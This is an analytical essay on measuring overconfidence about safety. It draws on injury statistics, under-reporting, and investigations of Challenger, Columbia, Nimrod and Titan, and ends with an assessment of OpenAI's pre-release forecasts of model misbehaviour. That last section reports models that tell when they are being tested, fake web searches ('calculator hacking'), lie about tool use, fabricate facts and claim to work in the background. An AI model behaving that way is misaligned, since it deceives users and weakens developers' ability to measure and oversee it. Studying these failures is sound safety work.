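The 200,000 hours in the injury rate are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. If a firm's 500 employees work a million hours in a year and have five injuries, its rate is 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.3. If the firm has two injuries the next year, its rate falls by 60%, and its managers may conclude that safety has improved. If the danger had not changed and the seven injuries fell at random across the two years, the second year would still have two or fewer 23% of the time.

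In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell and colleagues (2021) attributed 96–98% of the variation in the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) to chance and found no discernible association between the rate and deaths at work. They tested fatalities in general, not explosions, but explosions are rarer and share fewer causes with sprains and cuts, so the rate is even less likely to predict them. A very large employer can measure its injury rate precisely, but the rate still doesn't measure the risk of an explosion.

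### Fewer events or more silence

Leaks and near misses are better evidence about major accidents, but they enter the record only if someone reports them:

reports = events × share of events that people report

If reports fall from 100 to 70 in a year, the plant may have had 30% fewer events, or it may have had 125 events in both years while the share reported fell from 80% to 56%. A company that rewards low numbers gives its staff a reason not to report events, and managers who then see fewer reports may become more confident even though their information has become worse. BP's internal auditors warned in 2004 that the refining division's focus on outcome measures might drive "reporting underground".

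A rise in near-miss reports is just as ambiguous. Reports at the Texas City refinery increased from 701 in 2002 to 1,801 in 2004. Workers may have become more willing to report, but the refinery was probably also becoming more dangerous. Recorded leaks rose by half over the same period, and major incidents, which are hard to hide, went from two to five.

Under-reporting affects precursor analysis most when the missing events are serious. In the invented nuclear fleet, leaving out all 30 pump outages would lower the estimated accident rate by less than 1%, whereas leaving out the flood would lower it by 79%. Analysts should therefore worry more about one serious event misclassified as trivial than about many missing reports of trivial events. At Cherry Point, the Baker Panel's consultants found several near misses that BP had investigated less rigorously because it had underestimated their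 potential consequences.

One check is to compare the reports with an independent count. Clinic records can reveal injuries that never reached the safety department, and gas detectors can reveal leaks that nobody wrote down. Suppose staff report 60 leaks, detectors record 80, and 40 appear in both records. Staff reported half of the leaks that the detectors found. If they also reported half of the rest, the true total is

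60 × 80 / 40 = 120

An audit can also check a company's own safety data. BP's data for Cherry Point showed no overdue inspections in 2002, but its own auditors that year found 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels past their inspection dates. The refinery may have completed those inspections before it compiled its figure. But when the panel's consultants visited in 2006, they again found overdue inspections, and the panel questioned the validity of the refinery's data.

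The leak calculation assumes that the two records are independent, but large leaks tend to both trigger detectors and prompt reports, so the overlap is too big and the estimated total is too low. The check fails completely if one manager controls both records, for example by pressing the clinic to classify injuries as minor. Clinics also cannot count near misses, because nobody is hurt, and sensors can be wrong, as the level reading at Texas City was.

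Another check is the ratio of minor to serious reports. Minor events should greatly outnumber serious ones, so a low ratio suggests that minor events are missing. The Baker Panel calculated the number of reported near misses per major incident at each refinery:

| Refinery | Near misses per major incident |
|---|---|
| Carson | 36 |
| Toledo | 48 |
| Whiting | 169 |
| Texas City | 541 |
| Cherry Point | 1,770 |

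The panel thought it unlikely that Cherry Point really had over 35 times as many near misses per major incident as Carson or Toledo. A company assessment at Toledo in 2002 had found that employees were reluctant to report some incidents. The Whiting refinery had ten major incidents from 2000 to 2002 but reported no "high potential" incidents, meaning events whose most serious probable outcome was a major incident. Even if high potential incidents had been only as common as major ones, the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 22,000.

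The nuclear data contain a similar anomaly. Eastern Europe has fewer events at levels 0 and 1 than at level 3 or above, while the United States has about 16 times as many at the lower levels as at the higher ones. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their database is incomplete for minor events and that countries differ in what they publish. The American surplus of minor events therefore partly reflects openness, and a naive comparison of event counts would make the country that reports most look less safe.

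Ratios are unreliable when serious events are few. Cherry Point's 1,770 is based on one major incident in six years, and the 95% confidence interval for that count extends to 5.6, which would lower the ratio to about 320. A high ratio does not prove that a site is safe either, since Texas City had the second highest of the five. A firm that conceals half of its minor events and half of its serious ones will also have the same ratio as if it had reported them all.

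## What accident investigations reveal about earlier beliefs

Injury counts and near-miss reports contain only what people chose to report. After a disaster, investigators can often obtain memos, risk estimates and recordings that people inside the firm made before anyone knew the outcome. For example, BP acknowledged years before the Texas City explosion that injury rates could mislead. A survey taken after the accident can't supply this kind of evidence, because it records what people think once they know the outcome.

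The evidence from accident investigations can be extensive. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, spent about 20 months investigating the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review covered many thousands of documents, some from the 1930s, and interviews with hundreds of witnesses. In January 2018, OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, recorded a two-hour argument with his staff about the safety of the Titan submersible. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) draws on a transcript of that recording.

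Dated documents can also correct people's memories. Lawrence Mulloy managed the Space Shuttle's boosters at NASA's Marshall center. After the loss of Challenger in January 1986, he testified that everyone had known about the damage to the booster seals, and that the readiness reviews recorded it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the reviews for that flight did not mention the damage. Of two other Marshall managers who heard a telephone call on the eve of the launch, one remembered the boosters' manufacturer recommending a delay, and the other remembered it raising questions.

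The record usually has gaps. OceanGate's maintenance log refers to 12 incident reports, but the company could not find any of them for the Coast Guard. Investigators also knew of video footage they could not obtain because its owners were foreign citizens, whom they could not subpoena under US law.

### A coding procedure

To turn an investigation into a measurement, a researcher can fill in the same form for each important decision.

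The form starts with the belief, the date of the document that records it, who held it, and whether that person could have stopped the operation. The belief should concern a specific event, such as the loss of the vehicle on the next flight. Statements made after the accident go in a separate column, because the people who made them knew the outcome and may have had reputations to protect.

The coder should next record what evidence existed on that date and who had it, distinguishing data the firm held from conclusions someone had already drawn from the data. A firm that ignored an engineer's warning made a different mistake from one that never analyzed its measurements.

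The coder then records who dissented, what they asked for and what happened. Managers may accept an objection, answer it with new evidence, overrule it without any, fail to pass it on, or punish the person who raised it. Cautious engineers are sometimes wrong, so overruling one is not in itself a sign of overconfidence, and it matters more whether the manager had a good answer to the objection.

Finally, coders who do not know the outcome read the file and estimate the probability of an accident. If their estimates are consistently higher than the firm's, the firm was probably overconfident. At least two coders should work independently, and the researcher should check that they agree more often than chance would produce:

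κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Suppose two coders judge 100 decisions, each calls 30 of them overconfident, and they agree on 80. Expected chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, so κ is 0.52, which is moderate agreement. The coders probably need clearer definitions.

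### Challenger

Each of the Shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission traced warnings about the joints back more than eight years.

| Date | Evidence or objection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | A pressure test shows that the joint opens under load, although Thiokol's analysis said it would close | Thiokol schedules no further tests of the gap |
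| October 1977 | Marshall engineer Leon Ray calls leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" | No redesign |
| January 1978 and January 1979 | Two memos at Marshall object to the seal, and the first warns of "catastrophic failure" | The commission finds no reply to either |
| November 1981 | Hot gas erodes a primary ring on the second flight | Nobody reports it at the top-level review for the next flight |
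| December 1982 | Marshall accepts that the second ring is not a dependable backup | NASA reclassifies the joint as a part with no backup and keeps flying |
| July 1985 | A backup ring in a nozzle joint shows erosion | NASA imposes a launch constraint, which Mulloy waives for six flights in a row |

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall as low as 18°F overnight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Allan McDonald, its representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA found this unacceptable and asked for a reassessment. Thiokol's managers then reversed their position, though their engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's Shuttle projects, decided not to inform the program's higher managers.

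For the Challenger accident, the coding differs at each level of the organization. NASA's top managers thought the boosters were ready, but they didn't know about the waivers or the written recommendation against launching. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Marshall's project managers knew about the O-ring erosion and believed there was ample margin as long as the joints passed a leak check. The engineers thought it was too dangerous to launch in such cold, though even Roger Boisjoly, who argued strongly against the launch, had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures.

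Marshall's managers are the clearest case of overconfidence because they had the contrary evidence and still thought the margin was ample. McDonald conceded that the temperature data were not totally conclusive, but inconclusive data about a joint whose failure would kill the crew were a reason to doubt the margin. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the second ring encouraged the launch by convincing the decision makers that the Shuttle would survive even if the first ring failed, an assumption Marshall had formally given up three years earlier.

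The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this pattern the normalization of deviance. An anomaly that at first alarms people comes to seem normal after several flights survive it, and they judge the next anomaly against the new normal. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, including the formal procedure for waivers, and sincerely believed the joint was safe. Her conclusion points to overconfidence rather than a knowing gamble. The commission's findings only partly support this view. It found that NASA and Thiokol kept increasing the damage they considered acceptable, but also that NASA minimized the problem in briefings to management, which suggests that some people were more worried than they admitted.

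Normalization is easier to recognize after an accident than before one, partly because engineers can have good reasons to relax a limit, such as tests showing that a part tolerates more damage than they had assumed. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, reviewed normalization and two other theories of organizational risk and found that all three have significant limitations as a basis for assessing risk. To distinguish normalization from a justified change, a coder can list each date on which the accepted limit changed and record whether the justification was a new test or just another safe return, since a few safe returns are weak evidence of safety.

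### Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off the external tank. According to NASA (2011), the foam struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA had known about foam strikes for a long time, as PBS noted when the investigation board published its report. Managers had come to see them as damage to repair between flights rather than a danger to the crew. During Columbia's final flight, NASA engineers or managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The board's account, in Spaceflight Now, lists at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, testified that NASA's bureaucracy had prevented it from accepting a government mapping agency's offer to take the pictures,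 as Furniss reported.

The decision by Columbia's managers not to request pictures of the foam damage is hard to code as evidence of overconfidence. Managers who thought the foam was harmless had little reason to ask for pictures, but so did managers who feared serious damage and believed that nobody could repair it. The second group would not have been overconfident. Gehman said it was unknown whether the pictures would have changed the outcome. To distinguish the two explanations, a coder needs a document written during the flight in which a manager estimates the damage.

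In early briefings, NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* concluded that this view "did not reflect reality", and that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. NASA gave the briefings after the accident, when it had reason to defend itself, so they are weaker evidence of its earlier beliefs than they first appear and belong in the separate column. The requests for pictures were made during the flight, so they are much better evidence of how the organization was treating the danger.

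### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, minutes after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. BAE Systems drew it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In his 2009 review, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers.

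According to the Haddon-Cave review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Risktec reports the review's findings that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all played a crucial part in the loss, and that earlier incidents should have served as a "wake up call". Despite these incidents, the fleet kept flying with the fire hazard in place.

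The 30-year record was also less relevant than it seemed. The aircraft had all three flaws only from 1989, so roughly half of the record came from a safer design. A coder should therefore check whether a firm's record of safe operation comes from the equipment it uses now.

How far the safety case shows overconfidence depends on why its authors did poor work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Complacency is close to overconfidence, but a cynical author may write a worthless document without believing it. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" suggests complacency was widespread. A coder would need people's notes or emails from the time to establish what particular individuals believed.

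### Titan

OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, inspected the first Titan hull and on January 18, 2018, submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. At a recorded meeting the next day, he argued for more testing of the hull. Rush replied, "I think this is one of the safest things I will ever do", according to BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later.

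The quotation is rare because it is a dated statement of belief from the person who controlled the decision. But it concerns the first hull, and the hull that imploded in June 2023 did not yet exist. Rush received a great deal of new evidence between 2018 and the implosion, so a coder cannot assume that he still held the same belief in 2023.

In 2018 more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter urging Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, to follow established industry practice. In April 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking on a test dive and warned Rush about a possible flaw in the hull. OceanGate's director of engineering reviewed the sensor data and refused to approve that year's expedition to the Titanic. The following month an inspection found a large crack. OceanGate fired the director of engineering soon afterward, used the cracked hull for at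 least one more crewed dive, and retired it only after further tests. It tested the replacement on 11 dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before taking passengers to the Titanic at 3,840 meters.

Rush was confident mainly because he expected the hull's sensor system to give ample warning of a failure. He had some evidence, because loud acoustic signals had preceded failure in tests of small models and appeared in tests of the damaged first hull. But OceanGate never tested a full-size hull to destruction. A Boeing engineer testified that the hull could buckle without setting off an alert. Rush alone chose the thresholds for the green, yellow and red warnings, and no other employee could explain them. The system also discarded its history after each dive, so it could not track accumulated damage.

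On July 15, 2022, as Titan surfaced from its 80th dive, the people aboard heard a loud bang. Five of its eight acoustic sensors registered the noise, and the other three were probably broken. The strain readings shifted at the same moment. A new director of engineering noticed the shift and told Rush, who decided that the submersible had moved in its frame and that no further investigation was necessary. When a contractor raised passengers' concerns about the noise, along with other safety problems, a director told her she had "a bad attitude", and the company sent her home early. Titan made three more dives that summer and imploded on its first dive to the Titanic the next year.

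The Coast Guard's investigators plotted the strain readings against depth and saw at once that the hull had behaved differently after the bang. OceanGate had plotted the same readings against time, which hid the change, so it had the data before the accident but had not drawn the conclusion. A coder can fairly hold against Rush only the warning he received in 2022, when he knew about a bang and a shift in strain and had almost no evidence for his benign explanation.

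The U.S. Coast Guard attributed the decision to continue to financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence in the design. It also wrote that before the 2023 season the company had either not reviewed the readings, misunderstood them or willfully ignored them. Of these, misunderstanding fits overconfidence best. Someone reviewed at least part of the data and reported to Rush, so a complete failure to look is unlikely, but willful neglect remains possible. Rush's removal of people who objected makes it harder to decide between misunderstanding and willful neglect, because he may have been suppressing doubts he shared, or he may have been so sure of himself that objections seemed a waste of time.

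### Reviews that provide false assurance

NASA, the Nimrod team and OceanGate all carried out safety activities before their accidents, and those activities made people more confident. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term probative blindness for this problem of safety activities providing unwarranted assurance. They find it in everyday safety work and in past accidents. The probative value of an activity is how much its result should change a reasonable person's belief about safety.

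Bayes' theorem gives this idea a number. Let a be the share of safe designs that pass a review and b the share of unsafe designs that pass. After a pass,

odds of being unsafe = earlier odds × b / a

The ratio b/a is called a likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a pass carries no information. Suppose a design has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the review passes 95% of safe designs and 90% of unsafe ones. The ratio is about 0.95, and the probability after a pass is

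(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%

The review took time and produced a certificate, but it barely changed the risk. Even passing five independent reviews of this quality would lower the risk only to 7.8%. If a review passed only 20% of unsafe designs, passing it once would lower the risk to 2.3%. A manager who mistakes the weak review for the strong one will underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

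Reviewers can have an excellent record even if their approvals provide no evidence that a design is safe. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Scott Alexander (2022) describes experts who rely on a rule that is nearly always right, such as assuming that a noise is just the wind. They are useless in the rare case that matters, and their long run of correct answers builds false confidence. If 99% of designs were safe, a reviewer who approved every design would be right 99% of the time, but the likelihood ratio of an approval would be exactly 1 because safe and unsafe designs would be equally likely to receive one.

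Challenger's readiness reviews were weak evidence about whether the booster joint was safe. They produced several inches of paper that never mentioned the O-ring problem, so the paperwork would have looked much the same whether or not the joint was sound. Because the reviews may still have been good at finding other faults, researchers should estimate the likelihood ratio separately for each hazard.

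Firms rarely know a and b, but they can estimate b by giving reviewers designs with deliberate flaws. If the reviewers pass 18 of 20 flawed designs, the estimate of b is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. The reviewers must not know which designs are tests, and the flaws must be as hard to find as real ones.

A cheaper indicator is the share of reviews that changed a decision:

s = reviews that changed a decision / all reviews

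If every failed review changes the decision and u is the share of designs that are unsafe, then

s = u × (1 − b) + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

In the first example s is 5.5%, but a review that catches 80% of unsafe designs would give the same result if only one design in 150 were unsafe. A low share can therefore mean that reviewers miss most problems or that there are few to find. Engineers who expect a strict review may also fix faults beforehand, in which case the review improves safety without changing any recorded decision. A high share is ambiguous too, because reviewers can demand many trivial changes.

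Small samples also make the evidence hard to interpret. The launch constraint on the Shuttle's boosters stopped none of the six flights before Challenger. At the usual 5% level, that record alone is consistent with a procedure that would stop up to 39% of flights. The reasons for the six waivers would be more informative than the count.

Under OceanGate's risk index, each departure from ideal conditions counted as an anomaly, several anomalies counted as a strike, and three strikes required the company to cancel the dive. The Coast Guard found no dive that the company had cancelled for this reason. It also found no record of how the index was calculated, and the former employees it interviewed did not know. Without the calculations, an outsider cannot tell whether Titan never reached three strikes or nobody counted them.

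### Hindsight bias

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. In a further experiment, the effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

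An investigator who knows that an O-ring failed is likely to find the memos of 1978 and 1979 clearer and more alarming than their first readers did. In *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, Dekker (2002) proposes that investigators instead rebuild people's understanding as it developed and ask why their actions made sense to them. This is useful, but it can excuse too much, since almost any decision makes sense to the person who makes it. Under the coding procedure, coders therefore also judge whether the belief was reasonable given the evidence.

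Coders who use only documents written before an accident can still search them selectively. After Challenger, investigators looked for old warnings about the booster joints. If engineers had written equally strong memos about hundreds of parts that never failed, finding some about the joints would mean little. Lochridge's report has the same problem, because a reader who knows how Titan was lost will look first for anything about the hull. A fair test would score all 26 items in the report and count how many proved justified.

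Blind scoring addresses both problems. An assistant removes names and outcomes from the files, disguises recognizable equipment and mixes in files from operations that ended well. Each coder estimates the probability of an accident and then states whether the case seemed familiar, so that the researcher can exclude estimates from coders who recognized it. This works for an obscure chemical plant, though Challenger may be too famous to disguise from engineers. Giving a second group the same files with the outcomes included would also measure how much knowing the outcome biases the estimates. If informed coders average 25% and blind coders 8%, knowing the outcome has roughly tripled the estimated risk.

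### When a theory guides the search

Investigators also tend to find the causes that their theories lead them to look for. Vaughan advised the Columbia board and helped write its comparison with Challenger, so the board unsurprisingly saw normalization of deviance in both accidents. The board may well have been right, but its finding does not independently confirm her theory.

Leveson and colleagues describe a similar problem in the work of sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions and leave little time to recover. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred some industries' complexity from their accident rates. Leveson and colleagues also observe that readers can take a well-known collection of nuclear weapons near misses as proof of good luck or of robust defenses, depending on which theory they prefer. Reiman and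 Rollenhagen point out that even a major accident may fail to overturn a theory of safety, because people afterward explain the accident in a way that fits the theory.

A researcher can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what would count against the theory. For example, evidence that the firm kept its limits fixed or tightened them as anomalies appeared would count against normalization of deviance. Coders trained in different theories can also score the same files. Independence from the organization under investigation is a separate matter. The Nimrod review worked from Ministry of Defence premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but Pennington judged in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review's conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence.

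### Firms that never have an accident

An accident investigation can show that a particular firm was overconfident about safety. But nobody investigates most of the firms that hold the same beliefs and have no accident, so a collection of investigations cannot show how common overconfidence is or how much it raises the risk of an accident.

Suppose investigators find overconfidence in eight of ten firms that had accidents. If eight of ten similar firms without accidents were also overconfident, the finding would not help predict accidents. If only three of the ten were, overconfidence would look dangerous, but the evidence would still be weak. If the two groups were alike, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A convincing study would need dozens of firms in each group.

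Studying only successful organizations creates the opposite problem. Researchers of "high reliability organizations" studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other operations with few accidents, and attributed their safety to habits such as a preoccupation with failure. Leveson and colleagues reply that engineers had designed several of these systems to tolerate errors. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The good record may therefore owe more to the design than to the staff's habits.

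A comparison firm should use similar technology and face a similar hazard, with about the same exposure in the same years. The researcher then collects the same documents from both firms, such as the minutes of their last ten safety reviews and every written objection from the previous year. Access is the main obstacle, because firms seldom open their files unless an accident forces them to. However, a regulator could make access a condition of a license.

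Near misses offer a partial solution, because they often lead to an investigation while the firm still exists and its staff still remember the decision. But people also judge near misses with hindsight, so researchers should examine ordinary successes too. *HindSight 31* (2020), a magazine issue from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, asks why anyone should wait for a disaster when they can learn from day-to-day operations.

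Before Challenger, NASA launched six Shuttle flights under the same waived constraint, and all of them returned safely. Coders could score the files for all seven launches without knowing which was which. If they rated the managers' confidence in the booster joint as equally unjustified each time, the managers were already overconfident on the six flights that nobody investigated. If only Challenger stood out, the main error was probably the decision to launch in the cold.

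## Forecasts of AI misbehaviour checked after release

Frontier AI developers can check some of their safety forecasts within weeks, without waiting for an accident, because use of their models accumulates so quickly. Decades of nuclear operation worldwide might not have revealed even a threefold error in a predicted accident rate, but OpenAI can examine 700,000 conversations from a two-week period.

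Suppose a developer forecasts that a new model will insult the user in 10 of every 100,000 replies. In 700,000 replies, the developer should find about 70 insults. If the true rate is 1.5 times the forecast, it should find about 105. The chance of finding at least that many would be less than 1 in 10,000 if the forecast were right. A reactor operator would need 700,000 reactor-years of data to test a forecast of the same rate per reactor-year equally well.

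### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's forecasting method, deployment simulation, and tests it on the company's GPT-5 series.

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the current model, after software has removed identifying information. They pick user messages at random and delete everything that follows each one. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers add any that matter to their list.

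For each kind of misbehavior on the list, the researchers write a fixed set of instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The grader marks the simulated replies that contain the misbehavior, and the share it marks is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the list had 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremist material and unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine misled the user, for example by presenting invented facts as true. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

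Using real conversations removes one likely cause of overconfidence. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and if a model behaves better under test, its developer will forecast too little misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

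### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They scored forecasts for three releases. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and froze the forecast for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate of misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and the older tests did so in 7 (54%).

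That difference is less impressive when broken down by topic. Three of the older tests' six errors concerned extremism, where the tests found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the older tests seven, and both of the simulation's extra successes concerned help with violent wrongdoing.

The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each kind of misbehavior will stay as common as it was under the previous model. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test found no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives common behaviors the most weight. The simulation scored much better than the simpler forecast on lying about tools, which it predicted would occur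 in 198 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 207, up from 65 under GPT-5.2. It lost slightly more than that gain on fabricated facts, where it predicted a rate of 127 and the actual rate was 322, up from 268.

The simulation predicted the real rate more closely than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so in only three of the other nine, where smaller changes made the no-change forecast harder to beat. A forecast is most useful to a developer when the rate will change substantially, but the developer does not know beforehand whether it will.

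The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change would have been 11.0. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the simulation's forecast implies about 12 cases in 700,000 replies and the actual rate implies about 246.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as a browser tool that worked differently. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since replaced the sampling software that it suspects was mainly responsible, but it will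 need a later forecast to check whether that worked.

### Whether the errors lean toward optimism

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, counting forecasts 1.5 times too high the same as forecasts 1.5 times too low. This measures accuracy but not overconfidence, which is an error in one direction. Williams and colleagues report a strong correlation between forecast and realized rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this does not measure overconfidence either, because dividing every forecast by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

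A signed error keeps the direction. For n kinds of misbehavior with predicted rates r_i and realized rates q_i, it is

S = (1/n) × Σ ln(q_i / r_i)

Each ratio q_i / r_i is the K of the Poisson test, so S is the average logarithm of K. Logarithms make a doubling and a halving cancel. If a developer forecasts two behaviors at 10 per 100,000 each and they occur at rates of 20 and 5, S is zero, and the developer is inaccurate but not biased. A positive S means misbehavior was more common than forecast on average, and e^S converts S back to a factor.

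Williams and colleagues publish the rates needed to calculate a signed error, although they do not report one. For GPT-5.4, S is 0.39, so the forecasts were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Twelve forecasts were too low, seven too high and one exactly right. The table shows the four largest errors in each direction, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realized | ln(realized / forecast) |
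|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.03 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 1.26 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 1.11 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.93 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | −0.40 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | −0.38 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | −0.32 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −0.25 |

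The bias comes more from the size of the errors than from how many fell in each direction. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would arise by chance about 36% of the time. But the forecasts that were too low missed by an average factor of 2.2, while those that were too high missed by a factor of only 1.3.

Calculator hacking contributes a lot to the result. Without it, S falls to 0.25, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.3. The 95% confidence interval for the factor is 1.02 to 2.1 with calculator hacking and 1.01 to 1.6 without it, so both intervals barely exclude 1, the value for an unbiased forecast. Both are calculated as if the categories were independent, which is doubtful because one faulty simulation produced all the forecasts.

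Forecasts for the earlier releases were also too low on average. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the published figures allow the same calculation for all three models. The forecasts were too low by average factors of 1.3 for GPT-5.1, 1.4 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4. Of these 27 forecasts, 18 were too low and eight too high. For GPT-5.4, the assumption of no change was less optimistic than the simulation. Its S across all 20 categories was 0.15, or a factor of about 1.2.

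There is therefore moderate evidence of a small optimistic bias in the simulation. This bias is far smaller than the error of the Space Shuttle managers, who underestimated the risk by a factor of about 1,500, though their estimate concerned a much rarer event.

The bias shows that OpenAI was overconfident only if the people who approved the release believed the forecasts, and the published forecasts were made after that decision. The researchers registered a forecast on March 6, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These new forecasts used software newer than the model's release. Under the March forecasts, the advantage over the older tests was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). To measure what OpenAI believed at release, an outsider would need the March figures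 for each category and evidence of how managers used them.

Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, one in the comparison with the older tests and one in a GPT-5.2 rate. Each correction made the simulation look worse. The p-value for the comparison with the older tests rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory. They also write that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

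### Missing conversations and missed misbehavior

The main forecasts cover only part of what OpenAI's models do. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, employees' conversations and anything with a file attached. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the interface that other companies use to build the models into their products. In several of these settings a model can take actions, so a mistake could do more damage than a bad reply in a chat.

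Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the responses of files and tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had only basic information, a third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic sessions should improve forecasts, but the researchers checked misbehavior rates only by simulating GPT-5.4 with itself. They published forecasts for its successor, GPT-5.5, but no count of its misbehavior after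 release.

The grader is another weakness. If it misses half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the later count will both be half the true rate, so they will match exactly. Similarly, a safety survey cannot detect a misjudgment shared by everyone at every site.

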